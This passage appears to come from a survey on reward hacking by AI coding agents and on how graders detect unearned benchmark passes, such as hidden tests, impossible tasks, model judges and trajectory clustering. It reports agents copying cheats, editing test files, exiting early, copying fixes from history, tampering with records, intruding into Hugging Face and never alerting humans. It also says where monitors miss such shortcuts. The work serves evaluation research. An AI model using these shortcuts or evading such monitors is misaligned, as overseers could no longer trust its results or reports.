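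OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, which they could pass only with a shortcut. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out the common scheme behind the flags and could produce the right flag for any of their tasks. The tasks involved different programs and security holes, but one scheme generated all the flags, so an agent that had made no progress on its own task could use what others had found.

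After reading the ExploitGym paper, the agents wrongly concluded that the right flag would not be enough to pass. They thought the grader would also read the record of their actions to check that they had used the intended security hole, but it made no such check. They even believed that an agent that had already seen its flag in some other way could no longer pass.

Because the agents believed there was a second check, they did not rely on the flag alone. But this belief did not discourage them from taking shortcuts. Hundreds of them looked for general ways to make a flag appear properly earned, and this effort grew to include tampering with records and an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

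None of the agents alerted a human. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes tests based on this incident. The developers had trained the tested model to work in teams of up to nine agents that shared one reward. As training went on, the model became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of the three situations tested. The developers suspect this happened because training did not reward reporting, but they did not test that explanation.

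### Copying a colleague's accepted shortcut

The ExploitGym agents were an extreme case, with impossible tasks and an improvised way to communicate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents in more ordinary teams, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem had one faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade agents to cheat to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

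When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, only 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each entry marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

A single accepted cheat had a large effect on three OpenAI models:

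| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the team's instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, Vaid gave agents that sentence and an empty record, and 30 of 68 cheated. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 did.

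Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat partly because its acceptance signals permission and partly because it shows them how to cheat. When Vaid kept the cheat the same but added one line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected. A shortcut may therefore spread even when a grader catches it, if other agents can see the code.

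The agents had no common file to copy, and each one that cheated wrote its own code. The cheating also carried over to new problems less reliably than it spread between teammates. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Most of the effect therefore depended on whether the agent could still see the earlier exchange.

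Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents each, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors but not whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, and almost all of them had a cheating neighbor. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially early on. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning about the faulty test reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated despite a warning.

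### From one trained agent to others

Vaid's experiments mostly show a method spreading among agents working on the same problem. Hu and colleagues tested whether a shortcut could pass from one task to another. They took samples of passing code from two of the models that had learned to cheat in training and showed the samples to agents that had not. The samples came from other tasks, so the agents could reuse the tricks but not the solutions. The table shows how often an agent used one of the tricks after seeing ten samples.

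| Agent that saw the samples | Source mostly added the pytest file | Source mostly exited early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The pytest file spread more easily than the command to exit early, although both could pass any task. Hu and colleagues think this is because the file looks like ordinary test code that a programmer might reuse, whereas the exit command has no obvious place in a solution. A shortcut's spread can therefore depend as much on how it looks to other agents as on how many tasks it passes.

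Several smaller models hardly ever copied either trick, perhaps because they did not understand it. That explanation is less likely for GPT-5.5, which is a very capable model.

The order of the models is almost the reverse of what Vaid found, where the OpenAI models copied readily and the Claude model did not. The two studies used different model versions, and Claude Opus 5 copied far less than Opus 4.7. They also differed in how they presented the shortcut. Vaid's agents saw a colleague get past a test that no honest program could pass, while the agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment could have found honest solutions. A low copying rate in one setting is weak evidence that a model will resist shortcuts in another.

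Hu and colleagues also passed code along a chain of agents, each of which saw only passing samples from the one before. The agent that had learned to cheat in training appeared only at the start of the chain. Whether the shortcut survives depends on a ratio much like the one for training. Suppose each agent sees *k* samples and solves the task honestly with probability *u*. If one of those samples cheats, the agent copies the cheat successfully with probability *θ*. While cheating is rare, its share of the passing code changes by a factor of roughly *kθ*/*u* at each step.

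With five samples, a 10% chance of copying and an honest success rate of 80%, the factor is 0.63 and the shortcut dies out. If harder tasks lower the honest success rate to 25%, the factor is 2, so cheating doubles at each step while it is still rare. In the experiments, honest solutions likewise gradually replaced the cheats on the full set of tasks. On tasks that an agent solved honestly no more than half the time, the shortcut often survived after the original cheater had left. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, early exits became more common at later steps, and the code came with increasingly persuasive reasons for them.

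An agent can help a shortcut spread without copying it. Hu and colleagues found that a coordinating agent, which assigns tasks, could come to favor agents that cheated because their code passed more often. The coordinator never cheated, but it gave those agents more of the team's work.

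## How can a grader tell whether a single pass was earned?

To find out whether an agent earned a pass, an evaluator needs a second check, such as new tests, a comparison with the reference solution, or a judge who reads the trajectory. Every method in use misses some shortcuts and flags some honest work.

### Hidden tests and edited test files

The simplest method is to hold back some tests. An agent that copied the visible answers should fail the hidden tests, while a general solution should pass them all.

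*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared this method with two others on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, the test program and most of the test cases, and could edit all of them. The team held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent. They tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, then reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

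Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven had hard-coded answers, and three used heuristics, rough rules that happened to fit the visible tests. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests failed to catch three other heuristic solutions, all from Claude Code, because the hidden cases came from the same weak set as the visible ones.

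Nine of the problems had faulty tests, some of which accepted only one of several correct answers. In one problem, any pair of numbers that meets a condition is correct, but for the simplest input the tests accept only 20250126 and 1. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems and on only one of the other 145. Whether hard-coding counts as cheating on the faulty problems is debatable, since a correct program could fail their tests.

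The second method flags any change to the test files. It flagged six changes, all by Gemini CLI, and all six solutions were correct. In five cases, the agent had deleted the test program after passing, apparently to tidy up. The method found no unearned passes, and it can't detect hard-coding because hard-coding doesn't change the test files.

Neither method would reliably stop the SWE-bench exploit that rewrites test results. The exploit adds a new file instead of editing a test, and it would also change the results of hidden tests if they ran in the same environment.

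### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Researchers can avoid judging individual passes by making the task impossible. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had a language model change the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the instructions. In one problem, a program has to count certain numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Other tasks have two tests that require different results for the same input.

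For tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the team checked that the altered tests rejected both the reference solution and a patch that changed nothing. This left 349 tasks, each in two versions. The team told agents to stop and report any faulty test, so it counted every pass as a shortcut.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer, but only 2.9% of the contest problems altered the same way. It passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. To satisfy one contradictory pair of tests, it wrote a type of value that counts as equal to any text.

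This method labels passes more reliably than the others, but only on tasks built for the purpose. It measures how readily a model takes shortcuts, but gives little evidence of whether the same model earned a particular pass on an ordinary task. Gabor and colleagues also point out that in many of the recorded cheats the model corrected a wrong test, which broke the rules here but which a programmer might welcome elsewhere.

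### Running the patch beside the reference solution

On an ordinary task, an evaluator can run the agent's patch and the reference solution on the same new inputs and compare the results. Rajan first compares the text of the two patches, ignoring spacing and comments, to find exact copies of the reference solution. A language model then writes a short program that tries the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and notes which of them the bug report describes. Rajan runs this program twice on the reference solution, discards any input whose result differs between the two runs, and then runs the program on the agent's patch.

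The comparison keeps hackability audits from counting real fixes as exploits, since an attacking model that can't see the reference solution often writes the real fix by accident. Even a model that could see part of the reference and knew to avoid it wrote the real fix in 6 of 141 passing patches. In the audit with Claude Sonnet 4, the model had passed three of the 14 tasks that seemed hackable only by writing the real fix. Without the comparison, Rajan would have reported a hackability rate of 28.6% instead of 22.4%.

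But a patch can differ from the reference without being wrong. Many of the differences among the SWE-smith patches were harmless, and in 15 of those cases the agent's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, try to solve this problem by accepting only differences that violate the instructions. Their tool uses two language-model agents:

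1. The first agent sets up three copies of the project: one with the agent's patch, one with the reference solution and one with neither.
2. It breaks the instructions into separate requirements and looks for any that the patch may not meet.
3. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that the patch fails and the reference solution passes.
4. The second agent reads the test against the instructions alone and rejects it if it demands something they do not ask for.

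If at least one test survives, TestJack marks the pass as refuted. One refuted patch was for Navidrome, a music server. The task was to find the image files for each album and store their locations in the database. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch found the images but never created the database column for their locations. The benchmark's tests checked only that the program found the files, so the patch passed.

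Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passes by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%).

| Benchmark | Passes | Refuted | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% | 52.9% |
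| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% | 16.5% |

DeepSWE supplied most of the passes and 80% of the refutations, so the overall figure of 34.4% mainly describes that benchmark.

A refuted pass is not necessarily a shortcut. One patch for the Open Library website always reported one failed deletion, however many deletions had failed. This looks like special-casing because the test contained one failure, but the instructions also mentioned "one failure". Yao and colleagues make no claim about what the model intended.

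TestJack also depends on good instructions and a good reference solution. If the reference solution doesn't meet a requirement, the tool throws out valid tests of that requirement. Vague instructions cause the opposite error, where the tool keeps an unfair test. For example, the instructions for one DeepSWE task don't specify whether a text window counts as "following the end" when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution treats it as not following, but all 30 passing patches that the tool checked treat it as following. TestJack classifies instructions as unclear when they don't state a requirement and most models miss it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks have unclear instructions.

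### Are 43% or 1% of DeepSWE passes wrong?

Rajan also checked passes on DeepSWE. Of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong (0.9%), compared with TestJack's 43.5%.

The two audits' results are much closer before the final review. In Rajan's audit, 542 patches (40%) gave a different result from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two language models then screened these differences, and both classified 47 as wrong. A stricter model review confirmed 12 of the 47, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided.

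Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how the audits decide which differences count as faults, not from how they find them. The audits also covered different models and versions of the benchmark, and Rajan left out tasks that had already been repaired. Rajan's figure is a lower bound because a patch had to fail several reviews in a row. TestJack's may be too high if its reviewing agent treats debatable readings of the instructions as requirements. Language models made the final decision in both audits, so a sample labeled by experienced programmers would help settle the question.

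Another reason for caution is that the full version of TestJack and a lighter version often disagree about which passes to refute. The lighter version examines a few passes per task and reuses the resulting tests on all the others. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, it refuted 1,863 passes and the full version refuted 1,265, with only about 916 in common.

### How accurate are language-model judges?

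The most flexible method is to have a language model read what the agent did or submitted. This was the third method Gabor and colleagues tested, and they thought it worked best. GPT-5 read 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code, of which the team counted 12 as shortcuts. It missed two of the 12 and wrongly flagged three other solutions. Four of these five errors were on the problems with faulty tests. But 12 is a very small number of cases, and the team only spot-checked solutions that no method had flagged.

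Model judges are worse at catching shortcuts in larger projects. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 the transcripts of passes on their impossible tasks. The judges caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one SWE-bench task, the agent was supposed to replace outdated setting names in Django, but an altered test still required an old one. The agent kept giving the old name priority and said this preserved "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted this explanation.

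Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, found similar weaknesses in judges using TRACE, a set of 517 artificial trajectories checked by software engineers. The judges often excused a shortcut if the user in the conversation had accepted it or the agent had openly admitted it. They also mistook some shortcuts for ordinary bad engineering. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The paper calls this score a "detection rate", but F1 combines the share of shortcuts caught with the share of flags that are right.

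Showing a judge more of the trajectory does not always help. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a panel of three models that saw only the submitted code and its score missed 33 of 505 confirmed shortcuts and flagged none of 102 honest submissions. But other language models had helped confirm those 505, so the count leaves out any shortcuts that both they and the panel missed.

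*BenchShield* (2026) reports the opposite result for a judge that saw the task, the trajectory and the outcome. On 40 trajectories, it missed 65% of the shortcuts and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than guessing. A trajectory shows what an agent tried, but the judge may need the grader's code to determine whether the attempt affected the score. For example, a judge could detect o4-mini's edits to test files in CAISI's logs but miss that the harness had restored them.

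Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labeled some of the runs, mostly difficult ones. Where everyone gave a clear answer, each judge matched the human label in only 19 of 25 cases. When the judges agreed with each other, their answer still differed from the human label in 5 of 23 cases.

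Some questions can be answered by running tests instead of asking a judge. Rajan had a model write new tests to block known exploits and asked a judge whether each test would work. Running the tests could check 61 of the judge's "yes" verdicts, and 30 of them were wrong. In 14 cases, the new test rejected the reference solution, and in the other 16 it accepted the exploit. After Rajan automatically discarded tests that rejected the reference solution, 16 of the remaining 42 verdicts were still wrong.

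### What an AUC of 0.97 means

Many judges give each trajectory a suspicion score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Researchers often summarize such a judge's accuracy with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen trajectory that used a shortcut gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. The AUC is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge.

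Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the 3,632 exploits in Terminal Wrench and 2,352 honest runs. They also tested versions of the exploits in which a model had rewritten the agent's reasoning to remove mentions of cheating, and versions in which they had deleted everything the agent wrote except its commands. The last column shows how many exploits GPT-5.4 catches when the threshold is set to flag 5% of honest runs.

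| What the judge could read | AUC | Exploits caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.97 | 82% |
| Commands and rewritten reasoning | 0.95 | 62% |
| Commands and their output only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUC falls only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.92, while the share of exploits caught falls by almost half. An AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that flag too many honest runs to be useful. The last column is more useful to an evaluator who has to pick one threshold.

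The first row probably makes the judge look too good. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, point out that those trajectories still contained the instruction to cheat. A program that only counted words in the agent's first two actions also reached an AUC of about 0.97. The fall from 0.95 to 0.92 is therefore a fairer measure of how much the reasoning helps.

Belenky and colleagues also trained a small detector that costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much to run as the GPT-5.4 judge. It matched the judge's AUC of 0.95 when given the rewritten reasoning, but its AUC fell to 0.62 without reasoning. A version trained on commands alone reached 0.76. These detectors depend heavily on what an agent writes about its work, which is a problem if training teaches a model to cheat without mentioning it, as happened in OpenAI's experiment.

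### When half the flags are wrong

Even a good judge can give misleading results when shortcuts are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passes are unearned, and a judge catches 90% of the unearned passes but wrongly flags 5% of the earned ones. It will flag 45 unearned passes and about 48 earned ones, so only about half of its flags will be correct.

If the evaluator removes every flagged pass, about 907 remain. The true number of earned passes is 950, so the original count was 50 too high and the new one is about 43 too low, which is nearly as large an error.

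The same judge is more or less trustworthy depending on how common shortcuts are:

| Unearned passes in 1,000 | Flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 9 | 15% |
| 50 | 93 | 45 | 49% |
| 300 | 305 | 270 | 89% |

METR's study of GPT-5 shows that these numbers are realistic. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs, with a detector that missed 16.7% of cases and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, the detector would flag about 50 runs, and only 15 of them would involve reward hacking.

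Flags are still useful for deciding what to read, because a person can check 93 passes much faster than 1,000. An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can also correct the total without knowing which flags are wrong. But these rates vary so much between benchmarks that a figure from one may be useless on another. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes HackBench, a set of real trajectories for measuring these error rates, labeled with the commands involved in each shortcut.

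A judge's mistakes also tend to repeat. A judge that accepts "backward compatibility" as an excuse on one task will probably accept it on others, and one that mistakes a harmless habit for cheating may flag every run in which a model shows it. When many passes share one cause, a judge that reads them one at a time can get them all wrong for the same reason.

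## How can a grader tell that many passes share one cause?

An evaluator who finds 30 unearned passes still doesn't know whether to repair one thing or thirty. Finding out means comparing the passes with each other, in roughly this order:

1. Run simple agents that can't solve any task, and see what they pass.
2. Record what the agent did in each passing run, and group the runs that look alike.
3. Close the flaw that seems to explain a group, grade again, and count the passes that vanish.

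The first two steps only suggest a cause, and the third can confirm it.

### Agents that cannot solve anything

The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing. Wang and colleagues include this in their checklist for benchmark builders. If a task gives an empty response a score above zero, they treat its scoring logic as flawed.

τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service requests, has many such tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, report that an agent that returned immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. The grader checks whether the database ends up in the right state and, on some tasks, whether the reply contains a required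 text. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and so does doing nothing.

Although these passes share one cause, other agents can still earn their passes on the same tasks. An agent that read the rules and refused the refund did the work, but the grader can't distinguish it from an agent that did nothing.

A grader can run a random agent to find criteria that are too easy to meet by luck. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, uses a script that presses a random valid key each time. The script met several pass criteria too easily, so the developers tightened two, replaced one and dropped another. They then ran the script ten times on each task, and it met each remaining criterion in fewer than half of its sessions.

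An agent that submits the same file for every task can expose a different kind of flaw. No single file can repair both Django's username check and a plotting library, so if one unchanged file passes both tasks, the tasks probably share a flaw. The nine-line file on SWE-bench and the list of numbers on WebArena are examples of such submissions.

The hard part is choosing which file to test, because evaluators can only try shortcuts that someone has thought of. Real runs are a good source, since an evaluator can take a suspicious file from one passing run and submit it alone on all the other tasks. This also shows how many of those tasks the file passes. It won't find shortcuts whose content changes from task to task, such as copied fixes.

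### What the scores alone can show

Some shortcuts produce a pattern in the scores that a grader can see without reading trajectories. Agents normally pass fewer hard tasks than easy ones, but a shortcut that exploits a shared flaw often works equally well on both.

Suppose an agent's honest pass rate is 80% on easy tasks, 40% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones. In a random quarter of its runs, it uses a shortcut that always works. Its pass rates become 85%, 55% and 32.5%. They still fall as difficulty rises, but the hard tasks gain 22.5 points and the easy ones only 5. If the agent used the shortcut only when it was stuck, the rates would differ even less across difficulty levels.

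A pass rate can also stay flat across difficulty levels without a shortcut. Difficulty ratings often reflect how long a task takes a person, which may not match how hard it is for a model. Models may also remember solutions to well-known hard tasks from training.

Another sign is that a new version of an agent suddenly starts passing tasks from many unrelated projects. A shared shortcut could explain this, but so could a better model, a longer time limit or a fix to a harness that had been rejecting correct work.

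*HealthAgentBench* (2026) treats a task category as too easy, and drops it, if every tested agent passes every task in it. It also checks trajectories for unintended shortcuts, such as an evaluation script left where the agent could find it. This check is sensible because a leak that every agent used would produce the same scores as an easy category.

Sometimes the scores are higher than genuine solutions seem able to reach. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a cloud-scheduling task on which the best genuine programs scored about 0.01. Some programs by Gemini 3.5 Flash looked for the evaluation functions and used them to test candidate answers, and these programs typically scored above 0.015. After reading examples of both kinds, the researchers discarded every result above 0.015. A fixed cutoff like this would also discard a real breakthrough, and it would miss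 a shortcut that raised the score only slightly.

### What to record from each passing run

The shortcuts in earlier sections left different traces, and each kind of trace can also come from honest work.

| What to record | Shortcut it could reveal | Innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to files that the reference solution leaves alone | A new file that rewrites test results | The agent fixed the bug in a different place |
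| Exit codes and the number of tests that ran | A program that stops early and reports success | Some tests don't apply to that system |
| Commands | Copying the fix from the project history | Reading the history to understand the code |
| Websites visited | Copying a published solution | Installing software or reading documentation |
| Nearly identical changes on different tasks | One file reused everywhere | The agent always sets up its work the same way |

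CAISI found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewers, which flagged every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. Its staff could discard false alarms later but couldn't recover cases the reviewers had missed. Most internet use in CAISI's logs was for installing software. In cryptography challenges, agents also looked up numbers in FactorDB, a public database of factorizations.

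Evaluators should also keep the grader's output. Some agents in *BenchShield* attempted exploits that had no effect on the grader, and the reviewers could settle those cases only because they still had the score records.

Published trajectories let other people repeat the search. SWE-bench hosts the trajectories of its leaderboard entries, so after the leftover commits were discovered, people could assess how much those commits had affected the results.

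### Comparing groups of runs

A step that looks ordinary in one trajectory can stand out when an evaluator compares many. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 a step in which an agent searched the project history for the fix. Claude labeled the search "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after the researchers gave it the report describing this loophole.

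Their tool, Hodoscope, compares groups of runs, such as those of different models on one benchmark:

1. It splits each trajectory into single actions, such as one command or one edit.
2. A language model summarizes what the agent did and why, leaving out the names of projects and files.
3. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
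4. The tool places all the actions on a two-dimensional map and highlights areas where one group has more actions than the others do on average.
5. A person opens a few actions from the highlighted areas and decides whether they are a problem.

Without the summaries, actions can end up grouped by project instead of by purpose. On IQuest-Coder-V1's runs, a reviewer following the tool's suggested order would reach the first case of copying from the history after about 3 actions with the summaries and about 31 without them, which is no better than picking actions at random.

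GPT-5's shortcuts on ImpossibleBench formed several clusters, including one for changing tests and one for adding special cases. The researchers had to open only 12 actions to find them all. But these clusters group shortcuts by behavior rather than mechanism, so special-casing could form a single cluster even though each task needs its own repair.

Hodoscope works less well when every group uses a shortcut equally often, because no area of the map stands out. This limitation is serious because every model might exploit an easy shared flaw. Running the same model on another version of the benchmark could provide a contrast. Also, a shortcut that appears in only one run probably won't form a cluster.

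Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan estimate that the tool reduces the number of actions a reviewer must read to reach the first known problem by a factor of 6 to 23. This figure doesn't measure how many of the problems the reviewer eventually finds.

### How Meerkat searches for related trajectories

Meerkat, the tool that Stein and colleagues used on Cybench and on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, leaves more of the search to a language model. It represents trajectories in a form that lets it measure their similarity, then applies hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree of groups within groups. A group near the bottom of the tree might contain a few almost identical runs, while one higher up might contain all the runs in which an agent changed the test setup.

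An agent then searches the tree for a problem that the evaluator has described in words. It can open a promising group, read and compare some of its trajectories, and move on to related groups, so it doesn't have to read the whole collection or judge each trajectory in isolation.

A grader that compares trajectories across tasks can find evidence that no single trajectory provides. For example, when an agent adds a small test-configuration file in one run, it may look like normal programming. If the same file turns up in 40 unrelated projects, it is much harder to explain as part of 40 different repairs.

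For reward hacking, Meerkat did only modestly better than monitors that read one trajectory at a time. A large advantage is hard to show on ImpossibleBench, because a patch that special-cases a test is usually enough evidence by itself. On Cybench, Meerkat found a higher rate of cheating than CAISI had, but the two reviews counted different behavior as cheating, so this is weak evidence that grouping trajectories helped. Grouping is more useful for finding what many passes have in common than for deciding whether a single pass was legitimate.

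Deshpande and colleagues have better evidence that comparison helps a judge. They showed models one, five or ten trajectories at a time. Going from one to five improved the models' ability to name the right kind of shortcut by about 35%, and going from five to ten helped much less. The models also did better when 90% of the trajectories were honest than when only 25% were. A judge shown only a cluster of suspicious trajectories may therefore do worse than one also shown some ordinary trajectories.

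Like the detector that Belenky and colleagues trained, groups based on embeddings may depend heavily on how agents describe their work. An evaluator who suspects this could group the runs again using only commands and file changes.

### Closing the flaw and grading again

If the suspected flaw is in the grader, the evaluator can repair it and regrade the saved submissions. In the 100-task example from the first section, fixing how test results are collected would turn 24 of the 70 passes into failures. Because the submissions are the same, chance would explain little of this change unless the tests themselves give varying results.

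The evaluator should also regrade the reference solutions. If some of them now fail, the repair has broken something, and some of the passes that disappeared may have been legitimate.

When an agent has copied the answer, the evaluator has to remove the answer and run the agent again. Regrading doesn't help, because a copied fix is correct code and passes even a perfect grader. Copying happened in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that the benchmark's builders removed from software projects, because the removed code was still in the project history. Hodoscope's map showed a cluster of commands from MiniMax-M2.5 that read this history. The researchers told the maintainers, who fixed the flaw and updated the scores of five affected models.

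| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All these scores are close to multiples of one-sixteenth, so the benchmark probably had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five of its eight passes, and each of the other models lost two. Any one model could lose two passes by chance, but a drop in all five scores is better evidence of a shared cause. MiniMax-M2.5 also took 1,404 seconds after the repair, up from 376, which fits the explanation that it had been copying code instead of writing it.

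The drop in passes after a rerun may be much smaller than the number of copied fixes, as in Cursor's audit. According to Wang and colleagues, IQuest-Coder-V1 copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers, or about 100, but its corrected score was only 26 passes lower. An agent may also switch to a different shortcut once the first is closed, so a pass that remains after the repair may still be unearned.

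Fixing several flaws at once makes it hard to tell which one mattered. Cursor's stricter harness sealed the project history and restricted web access at the same time, so the drop in scores doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Testing only one repair at a time can also mislead, because some runs contain more than one shortcut. Of the 456 trajectories in *BenchShield*, 314 contained reward hacking, and 80 of those had at least two independent episodes. If an agent has both rewritten the test results and copied the fix, it will still pass after either repair alone. Evaluators should test each repair separately and then all of them together.

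### Nine bugs and 57,000 crashes

Fuzzing, a method of testing software, has a similar counting problem. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and saves the ones that make it crash, but thousands of those crashes may come from one bug.

Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, count two crashes as the same bug if one minimal fix stops both. They tested this rule on cxxfilt, a program that makes the names in compiled C++ code readable. Developers had kept working on cxxfilt for years after the version the team fuzzed, so most of the bugs had already been fixed. The team built 812 versions from the project's history and ran all 57,142 crashing inputs on each one to find which change stopped each crash.

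| How the team counted | Count |
|---|---|
| Crashes that a popular fuzzer, AFL, treated as unique because of the code they ran through | 57,044 |
| Different stack traces, using the three most recent functions | 595 |
| Bugs that separate fixes removed | 9 |

A stack trace lists the functions that were running when a program crashed. Counting by stack trace gave 66 times as many bugs as counting by fixes, and one bug produced 362 different traces. Counting by trace also merged different bugs, because about 16% of the traces came from more than one bug. One rare bug shared all its traces with other bugs, so someone who kept only one crash per trace could have missed it.

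Changing the level of detail doesn't reliably solve this. In an example from Klees and colleagues, one function corrupts some text, and another crashes later when it tries to print that text. Comparing the last three functions in the trace correctly identifies one bug. Comparing the last five counts it as two bugs, because two parts of the program call the faulty function. Comparing only the last two could merge it with a different bug that crashes in the same place. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes tools that calculate a coarse and a fine version of the trace, but neither version directly identifies the bug.

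The counting method can also change a comparison between tools. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, found many more "unique" crashes than AFL (*p* = 10⁻¹⁰) but only slightly more bugs per run, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.066). Counting different-looking shortcuts could similarly exaggerate the difference between two agents.

### When are two shortcuts one mechanism?

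The rule from fuzzing is nearly the same as the one-repair test for a shared mechanism, but it also requires the repair to be minimal, because a large enough repair could remove almost anything. Klees and colleagues found that one change to cxxfilt combined several fixes, so they split it into five. Likewise, a harness release that closes five loopholes should count as five repairs.

The team also checked that each crash hadn't disappeared by accident. They used tools that detect memory errors even when the program doesn't crash, and left a few crashes unexplained because they couldn't see why a change had stopped those crashes. An evaluator should likewise be able to explain why a repair removes a pass. A new time limit, for example, might make a cheating program fail only because it is slow, without fixing the flaw it exploits.

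Other fuzzing researchers use a similar rule. *FuzzerAid* (2022) checks its crash grouping against developers' fixes and labels crashes that match no known bug as unknown. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) warns that finding the root cause is hard and that the method requires every repaired version of the program. The method is easier for benchmark builders, who can usually write and test a repair themselves.

Whether passes share one cause can depend on which repair the grader chooses. On Terminal-Bench, one exploit replaced the download program, and another waited for the test script to arrive and then overwrote it. Supplying the test software in advance, so that the script didn't need to download anything, would stop only the first. Running the tests in a separate container that the agent had never touched could stop both. A grader would therefore count two causes if they chose the first repair, but only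 one if they chose the second.

Klees and colleagues admit that what counts as a distinct bug is subjective. The most useful practice is probably to name the repair next to each count, so readers can see what the evaluator grouped together.

### Measuring concentration

After grouping the unearned passes by mechanism, the evaluator can use two numbers to describe how concentrated they are. The first is the largest mechanism's share of the unearned passes. In the 100-task example, the shared flaw accounts for 24 of the 30, or 80%.

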